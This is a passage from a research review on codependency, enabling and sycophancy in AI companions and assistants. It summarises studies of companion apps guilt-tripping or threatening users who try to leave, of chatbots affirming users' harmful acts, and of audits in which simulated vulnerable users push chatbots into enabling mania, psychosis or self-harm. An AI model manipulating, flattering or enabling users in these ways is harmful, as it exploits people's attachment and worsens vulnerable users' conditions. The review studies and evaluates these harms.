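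The most important practical objection is that the codependency label treats ordinary care as an illness. Feminist critics point out that families and employers expect women to put others first, and that women are then called codependent for doing so. *The Burnout Concept* reports, though, that feminist ideas also helped to create the concept of codependency, by questioning self-sacrifice that people had regarded as natural. In cultures where people expect adult children to organise their lives around their parents, a high codependency score may simply show that someone is meeting those expectations. When Swedish researchers interviewed 32 parents of adult children with addictions, the parents had mostly encountered the word as something other people called them, at least at first.

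Some critics have proposed replacing codependency with "prodependence", which treats a relative's frantic helping as a normal response when someone they love is in danger. Others prefer to talk about stress or caregiver burnout.

Clinicians who still use the term reply that the distress is real, whatever it is called. Across the studies in the review, people with higher codependency scores tended to be more depressed, anxious and dissatisfied with life. Molina and colleagues want clinicians to recognise codependency as a way of coping that people often learn in childhood, without making it a diagnosis. Some people also choose the label for themselves. Eight British CoDA members told interviewers about unstable emotions and an unclear sense of who they were, which they traced to difficult childhoods. The label may help such people make sense of a lifetime of similar relationships and find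 others who recognise the problem.

Both sides can be right, because a word can help people find support without naming a distinct disorder, as "burnout" does. But "codependency" is a poor basis for predictions about anyone else, and most of the research is correlational, so it can't show that codependency causes the distress.

### Can an assistant be codependent?

One way to apply the idea to AI is to treat the assistant as the wife and the user as the drinker. The comparison fits well on the surface, because an ordinary assistant attends entirely to the user, rarely mentions feelings of its own and answers at any hour without complaint. This behavior looks severely codependent by Spann and Fischer's definition, but so does the behavior of hotel receptionists who follow their employer's script.

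A companion model lacks the codependent person's need to be needed. A wife whose only source of self-respect is caring for her husband might be worse off when he recovers. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, but it doesn't leave the model worse off when a user recovers and stops writing.

The company behind a companion app does lose money when a user leaves, because subscriptions, advertising and extras all depend on people coming back. That gives it a reason to keep users, but gyms have the same reason to keep members and aren't usually called codependent. Wanting to keep users also doesn't predict self-sacrifice, and it can favour honest advice if users stay with products that help them.

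The comparison with codependency would be more useful if it predicted something that sycophancy doesn't, and it does suggest one test. A codependent helper should become less supportive as the other person gets better, because recovery threatens the helper's role. Researchers could send an assistant two versions of a message, one from a user who is struggling and one from a user who has made friends and expects to write less often. If the assistant discouraged the second user, "codependent" would describe a real pattern, whatever caused it. If it supported both, the simpler ideas of enabling and sycophancy would be enough.

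### When the user becomes the caretaker

The roles can also reverse, so that the AI companion appears to have needs and the user looks after it. The most detailed evidence is in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), for which Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI. All the relationships began when the person was between 18 and 25. Each interview took about an hour, and 13 people then shared chat excerpts in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation. Six of the 16 had their relationship with a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, rather than a companion app.

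One woman told her AI companion every morning that she loved him. He would repeatedly ask whether she really did or was only using him to meet some need, and he kept doubting her however often she swore that she did. This is the reassurance loop from OCD, with the companion in the patient's role and the woman in the relative's. She came to think that he was insecure and might need company more than she did, because he could feel alive only while they were talking.

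A man whose companion was ChatGPT told it he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when he got busy or his life improved. He asked what was worrying it. The message is a good example of what the recovery test would be used to find, because it presents his getting better as a threat. Still, it is only one message, and other companions encouraged people to go out. One told a woman she should talk to people, but added that until she did, she would always have her companion.

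Companions typically told users that they would always be there, and sometimes that family or friends might not understand them as well as the companion did. They also kept asking follow-up questions when a conversation could have ended. In the worst case, a woman tried to leave a possessive companion on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships. Another woman's companion would get angry and block her. She used up her free messages trying to win him back and had to pay for more.

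Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that use people's urge to look after a relationship in ways that benefit the product at the user's expense. They conclude that companions are "designed" to hold on to users, but their evidence shows what the companions wrote and how people felt about it, not what any company intended. The sample is also small, some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share.

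The researchers say these companions foster "co-dependency", though they didn't measure it. Comforting someone who seems upset is ordinary kindness, and a user who comforts a chatbot may have no wider problem with relationships. Calling these users codependent would repeat the mistake that critics found in the treatment of drinkers' wives.

### What companions do when people say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested a larger number of conversations as someone tries to leave. They first checked that people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 11% and 23% of the conversations in three sets included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

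They then had GPT-4o play the user on six popular companion apps. It made small talk for four messages and said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two researchers judged whether each reply tried to manipulate the user into staying:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

On average, the first five apps gave manipulative replies to 37% of goodbyes. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which many friends also do. About a fifth of the manipulative replies, or roughly 8% of all goodbyes on those apps, implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Most goodbyes didn't get that response, but the chats were brief and the user and companion had no history.

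To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The wording of the neutral goodbye differed slightly between the two experiments.

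| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "No, you're not going", while grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
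| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The needy message kept people longer than a neutral goodbye, but it was the least effective of the five tactics and one of the most off-putting. Guilt didn't explain why people stayed. Among those who wrote back to the needy companion, just over half were polite and about a fifth objected. One person cheerfully told the companion that it was going to stop existing, and another assured it that it had been "more than enough".

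This doesn't rule out that people take on the caretaker's role, because guilt usually depends on a relationship and these people had known the companion for only 15 minutes. The researchers also found no difference between 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, but both were short, and they tested only the hint about one more thing. By contrast, the woman who reassured her companion every morning had been with him for more than a year.

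### Guilt in longer relationships

Two further studies suggest that guilt does appear when people use companions for longer. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults, excluding pure role-play. One user, whose companion had just expressed support and admiration, said they felt guilty for not making enough time for it. They also worried that the companion no longer cared whether they came back.

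The researchers looked for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that is compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's independence. They found at least one in 63% of 114 conversations. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a real companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy. Only five conversations included a statement that the user didn't need to talk to other people. About 61% of the messages showing any of the 14 behaviours came from just five conversations, so the heaviest reliance was concentrated in very few people.

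Twelve conversations (10.5%) showed signs of harm connected with the AI, mostly negative emotions and dependency. The study can't show that overreliance caused the harm, and people who donate their chats may not be typical users. Like critics of codependency, Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating attachment itself as a disorder, especially in people with few other sources of support.

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from teenagers. Some posters described characters that acted upset when told the user would be away. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. The chatbot's apparent need may have competed with a human relationship in this case. But practising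 romantic conversations with an AI gave another poster the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

The posts can't show how common either experience is. The researchers never verified anyone's age, and their search favoured posts that mentioned attachment together with distress or social problems. But the accounts show that reminding users they are talking to a machine may not prevent guilt. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companions not express neediness, jealousy or distress when someone leaves. A developer could follow that advice and still make the companion warm, for example by having it say "I enjoyed this, sleep well" without asking the user for anything.

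### Where the neediness comes from

Users prompt some of this behaviour themselves. Someone who asks ChatGPT to be a devoted girlfriend has invited lines from romantic fiction, and a long shared history may encourage more of them. But this can't explain GPT-4o's replies to goodbyes, which followed only small talk in a new conversation. Users also can't always turn unwanted behaviour off. The woman with the insecure companion also told it to stop steering their conversations towards sex, but it continued.

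The character's design also matters. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book the woman didn't know well. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so the differences between apps may partly reflect who wrote the characters. Replika offers a single companion, so the company's own instructions or training probably contributed more to its 31% than characters written by other users did.

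Commercial pressure is a plausible influence, but it doesn't explain the pattern alone. Flourish, the app with no manipulative replies, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. That fits the commercial explanation, but Flourish is just one app and differs from the others in several ways. The other five all profit from continued use, yet their rates of manipulative replies ranged from 13.5% to 59%.

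A company that understood these results and cared only about keeping customers would probably avoid needy messages and use the hint about one more thing. A company that trained its model to lengthen conversations could end up with a needy companion without intending to, because 42 seconds is longer than 16 and the intention to quit doesn't show up until later. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it gave too much weight to users' immediate approval.

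None of the studies can establish whether the behaviour comes from training or from developers' instructions, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. To separate the causes, researchers could send the same goodbye to one model playing several characters, then to several models playing one character. They could also vary what the user had said beforehand. Outsiders can already do much of this, but to measure the effect of training, they would also need the company to let them test the model as it was before that training.

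## Experiments on people who confide in affirming AI

A companion app may combine pleas to stay, flattery and months of shared history, so it is hard to tell which of these affects people. To isolate the effect of affirmation, researchers have to keep everything else the same and randomly assign who receives it. Several teams have now run such experiments, mostly with ordinary adults, and the longest lasted about a month.

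### Three weeks of agreement

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues report the most thorough test, five studies with 3,075 Americans, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favorable results afterwards.

The first three studies were short. People said they wanted much more understanding and validation from someone close to them than from AI. But other participants who discussed a personal problem with an affirming AI felt more understood and validated than those who used a neutral one. They rated its practical advice no higher. In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of these AIs, then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the affirming AI expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood, and were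 more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

The main trial randomly assigned 1,364 adults to four groups for three weeks:

- An affirming AI agreed with their views and supported them.
- A neutral AI offered several perspectives and took no side.
- A challenging AI questioned their views and gave counterarguments.
- A control group used no study AI and only filled in surveys at the start and end.

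All three AIs were the same version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone. GPT-4o tends to validate people even without instructions to, so the researchers added a second step to remove validation from the neutral replies. Each person in the AI groups had 12 conversations. They picked topics from a list of situations in which they might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

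The table compares the affirming AI with the neutral one. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Affirming AI compared with neutral AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over AI as a source of advice | Smaller (*d* = 0.19) | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower (*d* = 0.20) | Yes |
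| Time spent with other people | Almost the same (*d* = 0.03) | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | Slightly lower (*d* = 0.08) | No |
| Intellectual humility | The same (*d* = 0.01) | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Slightly higher (*d* = 0.06) | No |

The two significant effects are small. Average satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7 with the affirming AI and 5.70 with the neutral one. A randomly chosen person from the affirming group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the type of AI made no difference. The preference for advice from close friends and family over advice from AI was 0.37 points smaller in the affirming group, whose members were nearly as inclined to ask the AI as to ask friends and family.

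Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because they compared the AI with the people in their lives. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points less understood by the AI than by the people in their lives, but in the affirming group the gap was only 0.13. This change in the gap statistically accounts for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction between the groups. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned the AI, not the feeling of being understood, so something else about the conversations could have affected both that feeling and satisfaction. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, not one of the trial's main outcomes. Because the comparison is with the neutral AI, the result can't show whether the affirming AI made people less satisfied or the neutral one made them more satisfied.

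The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so the AI had no memory of earlier ones. People still felt more understood as the weeks passed, especially by the affirming AI. Its instructions hadn't changed, so the increase probably came from the users, who may have become better at explaining themselves or more comfortable doing it. A product with memory might have larger effects. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI, says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that models tend to become more sycophantic the longer someone uses them. However, the trial used topics on which affirmation was especially risky, and someone who mostly asks about recipes and spreadsheets would get much less affirmation.

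The effects were no stronger in people who had weaker social networks, were more agreeable or already trusted AI advice. This counts against the idea that affirming AI mainly changes lonely people. But a sample that resembles the general population includes few severely isolated or ill people, so it provides little evidence about them.

### Which AI people choose

In the fifth study, 500 people had a brief conversation with each of the three unlabeled AIs, in random order. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming AI, compared with the third expected by chance.

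People who chose the affirming AI tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and people who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to call its advice objective. Many people therefore seem to have known what they were getting. Someone whose partner has just left may reasonably want sympathy that evening rather than a second opinion.

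The result casts doubt on whether letting people choose an AI's personality would protect them from sycophancy, because most would choose the affirming one. But 45% chose something else after only three exchanges with each AI. Nobody has tested what people choose after several weeks, when the advice has had time to turn out well or badly.

### Being told you are right

Cheng and colleagues studied how affirmation affects people in a conflict. The final version of their paper, published in *Science* in March 2026, adds a third experiment and brings the total to 2,405 participants.

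It also gives fuller figures for the 11 models. On everyday advice questions, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' rate was higher by an average of 48, apparently in percentage points, which would put it at about 87%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all by writers who had been judged to be at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

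The rates for the everyday questions and the harmful acts are based only on replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 everyday questions, less than a third, and the 87% applies only to those replies. When the researchers counted the replies in other ways, the models still endorsed more than people did.

The human advisers were also strangers or professional columnists. In *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Simanaitis (2026) quotes a letter to *Science* from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who objects that people flatter each other too and that highly rated online comments may not reflect how they behave in real life. Cheng and colleagues agree in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that no single human baseline is right, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They don't know whether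 friends would agree with the user more or less than strangers do. This matters for comparisons with families, because a drinker's wife knows him, unlike strangers on Reddit.

In two of the experiments, people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged in the wrong, and read a reply that either sided with them or told them they were at fault. In the third, people recalled a real conflict, such as leaving someone out, and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the AI to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour.

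| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right, after affirmation rather than criticism | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like replies | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the imagined conflicts, people also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. A written message is better evidence than a rating, though nobody had to send it.

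A warm tone did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by making an agreeable chatbot sound colder or by reminding people that it is a machine.

### Why people didn't blame the other person more

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether affirmation made people less satisfied with others by turning them against the person they had fallen out with. In this separate study, 1,099 people discussed a conflict once. Compared with those who talked to the neutral AI, those who talked to the affirming one didn't blame the other person more and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. At first sight, this seems to conflict with the results in *Science*.

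The most likely explanation is that Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with criticism, so some of the difference may come from the criticism. For example, a woman who left her sister out of a birthday dinner might rate herself 5 out of 7 for being in the right. An affirming AI might raise this to 5.2, a neutral one might leave it at 5, and a critical one might lower it to 4.2. The difference between affirmation and criticism would then be one point, about what the live experiment found, even though affirmation contributed only 0.2. These numbers are invented, but none of the three experiments had a neutral group that could rule them out.

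Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. If so, comparing affirmation with neutrality could make affirmation look less harmful than it is. Ibrahim and colleagues reduced this risk by removing validating language, and people did rate the neutral AI as less validating, but some may still have taken an even-handed answer as agreement.

The two teams also measured different things. The woman may feel entirely justified in leaving her sister out, and see no reason to apologise, without blaming her sister for being upset. Affirmation could make her less likely to ring her sister without changing her opinion of her.

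Cheng and colleagues found that the affirming AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. In the three-week trial, the affirming AI's advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of others. Both teams agree about what the AI wrote, but how much it changed people is still an open question. Researchers could test this by asking people how right they feel before and after talking to an affirming, neutral or critical AI, and measuring both blame and willingness to apologise.

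If criticism accounts for most of the effect, removing flattery might not be enough to get someone to apologise. A chatbot might sometimes have to say that the user was wrong, as the more direct partners did in research on couples.

### A month with a friendlier AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how friendly the AI was rather than how much it agreed with users. A relationship-seeking AI joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed interest in getting to know the user. It could still tell users they were wrong, so the trial is more informative about companions than about sycophancy.

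The researchers found a pattern of internal activity in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, that made it more relationship-seeking. By adding different amounts of this pattern or subtracting it, they made five versions of the model, from very warm to very cold. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, to emotional topics or politics, and to an AI with or without memory. Participants talked to their assigned AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

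In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the cold versions, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People had grown a little tired of the warm AI and begun to like the cold one. A company that relied on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot later. People never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

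Attachment went the other way. People with a warm AI felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also keener to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it. For example, a smoker may get little pleasure from the tenth cigarette of the day and still want it badly.

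Some people showed this split individually, becoming sadder at the end of conversations while liking the AI less. The researchers estimate that one more person would develop this pattern for every 23 given a warm AI instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also discussed emotional topics. They call it a dependency profile, but it isn't a diagnosis, and a person could fit it without being harmed or having trouble stopping. About 23% of all participants fitted it, including some with a cold AI.

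At the end of the month, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a parallel study where people talked to the AI only once. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, and some people may say goodbye just to be polite. Overall, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a warm AI than to a cold one.

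People liked a moderately warm AI most and became most attached to it, and they found the warmest version a little off-putting. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth. The AI's memory made little difference to most outcomes, even though people noticed it.

The results for wellbeing were mostly null. People felt about 2.5 points better after talking to a warm AI than after talking to a cold one, but the benefit shrank over the month. By the end, those with a warm AI were no better or worse on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or on a measure of loneliness and social connection. People assigned to emotional topics ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics (0.06 standard deviations). But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation,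 so Kirk and colleagues suspect that they missed a benefit rather than suffered harm.

The trial's results also differ from those of Ibrahim and colleagues on one point. People felt less understood as the month went on, particularly by the warm AI, whereas people in the American trial felt more understood. An AI that agrees with people may keep them feeling understood for longer than one that befriends them, but this is only a guess because the trials also differed in their models, topics and questions.

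### Does heavy use do harm?

News reports about AI and loneliness often rely on another four-week trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

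The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that these assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Worryingly, people who chose to use ChatGPT more than the trial required socialised less and reported more dependence and problematic use. But because they decided for themselves how long to chat, this result is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. For example, a man who has just moved to a new city may spend his evenings with ChatGPT because he has nobody to see.

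The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether talking to ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it. It also didn't vary sycophancy, so its null results don't contradict the findings of Ibrahim and colleagues. In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either a companion chatbot or word games without a chatbot, and found no significant overall effect on their social health.

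*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides longer-term but correlational evidence. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Chatbots may have displaced time with others, or people with little company may have turned to chatbots. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured in-person contact only at the second survey. Heavier chatbot use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. The associations were small, and the 63% who didn't answer the second survey may have fared differently.

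People who use AI for emotional support describe benefits. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries from 24 adults who used AI this way at least weekly, then interviewed them. All 24 valued the convenience, and many liked being able to get an answer when nobody else was available. Most said that AI gave them useful information and positive emotions, with fewer social and privacy worries than confiding in a person. The study included only frequent users, so it left out people who had tried AI and disliked it. Still, someone who would otherwise have told nobody about a problem may be better off telling a chatbot, and none of the trials looked specifically at such people.

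### Relief, later harm and lost contact

The prediction from the family research was relief now and a worse problem later. People did feel better after talking to the affirming AI than after talking to the neutral one, and Kirk and colleagues found a similar effect with a warm AI. There is much less evidence of a worse problem later. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional wellbeing between the three AIs. Slightly lower satisfaction with other people is a drawback, but it doesn't mean the worry someone took to the AI has returned.

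The trials couldn't really test this prediction. A woman might discuss her job on Monday and her sister on Wednesday, and nobody checked whether she was worrying about her job again by Friday. Nobody followed participants for months or specifically recruited people with OCD or another condition that makes reassurance risky. A month of affirmation or warmth probably does little harm to ordinary adults' mental health, but the prediction remains untested for people whose relatives keep a fear going by reassuring them.

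The evidence is mixed on the other prediction, that an accommodating source would displace people who push back. After three weeks, people who used the affirming AI were more open to asking it for advice and less satisfied with the people around them, but they spent just as much time with those people.

Time together may be the wrong measure, however. A man could still go for a drink with his brother every Thursday but stop mentioning his marriage because he feels he has already talked about it enough. He would then lose his brother's honest opinion. The psychologist Anat Perry told Scientific American that people learn from the friction in such conversations, even though it feels unpleasant. To find out whether participants are losing that friction, researchers could ask them each week whom they had told about the problem they took to the AI, and whether anyone had disagreed.

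## Finding enabling in audits and real chat logs

Researchers would struggle to justify giving people with OCD, mania or psychosis a flattering chatbot for a month to see who got worse. Some have instead had a language model play the patient. Others have studied real conversations, either from people who say a chatbot harmed them or from a company's records.

### Simulating vulnerable users

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, built a simulation called SIM-VAIL and used it to test nine chatbots. They chose five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of being abandoned. They then crossed these with six things a user might want from a chatbot:

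- agreement with a distorted belief
- reassurance that helps them avoid something
- a close or exclusive relationship with the chatbot
- agreement that their symptoms are nothing serious
- permission for a risky action, or help with it
- admiration for their distress or extreme state

This gave 30 user profiles. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played each one and talked to each chatbot three times, making 810 conversations. Each conversation lasted at most ten turns of one message and one reply. The simulated user had instructions to steer the chatbot towards an unsafe reply without revealing the aim, and could stop early once it got one. An automated judge scored every turn, and each conversation as a whole, from 1 to 10 on 13 measures related to mental health. These included flattery, reinforcing false beliefs, encouraging dependence and playing down symptoms.

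The researchers were looking for what they call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which normally supportive replies repeatedly reinforce whatever keeps the user's problem going. An earlier version of the paper, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues' *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), sketches one for mania. Suppose a woman has slept three hours a night all week and is planning to open a restaurant. The chatbot tells her the idea is brilliant and her energy is inspiring. She feels understood, stays up all night writing menus, and comes back with a bigger plan and even less sleep. The same enthusiasm might not harm a well-rested user. The idea is close to CRAFT's definition of enabling, which depends on what an act reinforces in a particular person.

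Overall concern was highest for psychosis and mania, lower for depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for OCD. The effect of what the user wanted also depended on the vulnerability. For example, when depressed users wanted admiration for their suffering, the chatbots did more to enable self-harm. Healthy simulated users with the same six aims got safer replies, but they also brought milder problems, such as putting off a difficult email. The comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect of the user's vulnerability from the effect of what they wrote.

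Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Claude models also played the user and judged the replies, which might have favoured Claude. When GPT-5 did both instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest. In a separate check, models scored their own replies more leniently than other models did. Most of these companies have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date.

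Scores rose as conversations went on, fastest for mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe, some got worse gradually or almost at once, and others recovered. The simulated user kept pushing for an unsafe reply, so this is only weak evidence that conversation length alone makes chatbots more accommodating.

The researchers also tested whether changing one message could affect the rest of a conversation. In 482 conversations, they replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 on the ten-point concern scale with a safer one. The chatbot's later replies were safer by roughly half a point for at least five more turns. Rewriting the user's previous message to sound calmer had a much clearer effect on the chatbot's next reply, which suggests that the chatbots were largely following the user's lead.

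The researchers ran these experiments because a peer reviewer had objected that rising scores don't prove there is a loop. In their response, they acknowledged that the simulated user's side is still hard to interpret, because it was instructed to keep pressing. The last step of the loop, in which the person gets worse, is also still an assumption, because a simulated user has no illness to worsen. The University of Oxford, where some of the team work, warns that the results don't estimate how often chatbots do this in ordinary use.

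To check the automated scores, the researchers asked 27 doctors to rate 375 single exchanges. The doctors' ratings correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41. The researchers conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician. That is fair, but the doctors often disagreed about how harmful a reply was, so matching their reliability is a low standard. Most of the doctors didn't give a speciality, and those who did were mainly general practitioners or other non-specialists. A psychiatrist who scored whole conversations agreed with the judge more closely (0.73), but had also helped write the user profiles.

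### Why OCD scored lowest

The low scores for OCD give little support to Zaboski and colleagues, who expect reassurance from chatbots to interfere with its treatment. Of the six aims, reassurance also produced the least concern. The scores may be low because developers have trained chatbots to recognise OCD and decline to offer certainty. An unnecessary "you'll be fine" is also plainly less dangerous than telling someone that the neighbours really are spying on them.

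But according to the paper's supplement, the headline score measures behaviour that is concretely concerning or dangerous, such as deception or endorsing harm. Feeding a cycle of reassurance or avoidance has a separate score, so a chatbot that told someone they were "100% safe" could do badly on that score and fairly well on the headline one. When the researchers analysed all 13 scores together, OCD conversations leaned towards dependence, avoidance and reassurance rather than harm to others. This is the kind of risk the theory predicts, even though overall concern was low.

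Concern also rose for OCD when the user relied on the chatbot to manage their anxiety and wanted to check in whenever it increased, and when the user asked for help organising or justifying their rituals. For example, a man might ask for the quickest order in which to check every window before bed. If the chatbot gives him a list, it is helping with a compulsion, as many relatives do.

Ten turns may also be too few to show the problem. The judge scored each turn without the earlier ones as context, so "yes, the oven is off" would score the same the first time and the ninth. The whole-conversation score could reflect the repetition, but not if a real user asked in a new chat every morning.

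A good reply is also hard to define. The doctors' instructions listed excessive reassurance as a concern, but their example of a safe reply is itself reassuring. In it, someone is afraid that having thoughts of stabbing their girlfriend means they want to do it. The chatbot says their distress suggests the opposite, explains that such thoughts are common and treatable, and recommends a therapist. This is accurate and kind, and it may be exactly what someone needs to hear once. But the person's message begins "but what if", so they may already have had an answer that didn't satisfy them, and a doctor who sees only one exchange can't tell whether they have.

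Another reviewer pointed out that most people who don't know how OCD works would offer reassurance too, and asked whether chatbots should do better. The researchers replied that reassurance can be therapeutic, but that chatbots should meet a higher standard because they are available to so many people at all hours and can seem authoritative. To test whether they do, researchers could have the same simulated user return every day for a month to a chatbot with memory, and report the reassurance score separately. The existing transcripts are public, so others can check how often the chatbots offered certainty.

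### AI counsellors as "enablers"

Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, use the word "enabler" for one of four roles that an AI counsellor can play in harming a client. The role depends on who started the harm and how directly the counsellor took part:

| | Counsellor takes a direct part | Counsellor takes an indirect part |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor starts it | Perpetrator | Instigator |
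| Client starts it | Facilitator | Enabler |

If a client says he is a burden on his family, a counsellor who gives him more reasons to think so is a facilitator, while one who merely goes along with it is an enabler. The researchers combine the four roles with seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging dependence, blaming the client and treating normal emotions as a disorder.

This definition is narrower than the one family researchers use. It fits a wife who tells her husband that his drinking isn't so bad well, but a wife who buys his beer would be closer to a facilitator. The Behavioral Enabling Scale counts both as enabling. Unlike CRAFT's definition, this one also leaves out whether the reply reinforces the problem.

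MHSafeEval's failure rates are too close together to help a clinic decide which model to avoid. All eight models tested failed in at least 91% of cases, and one failed in 99.7%. The researchers were deliberately looking for each model's worst behaviour, and a severity score of 2 out of 5 was enough for a conversation to count as a failure. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, both played the clients and judged the counsellors, though Lee and colleagues report that its judgments agreed strongly with people's. The test is more useful for finding bad replies that developers can then try to fix.

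### Logs from people who were harmed

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 real users, most of them exchanged with GPT-4o. Some users answered a survey about harm from chatbots, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Journalists had referred some participants after investigating their stories. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process, or showed no sign of delusions.

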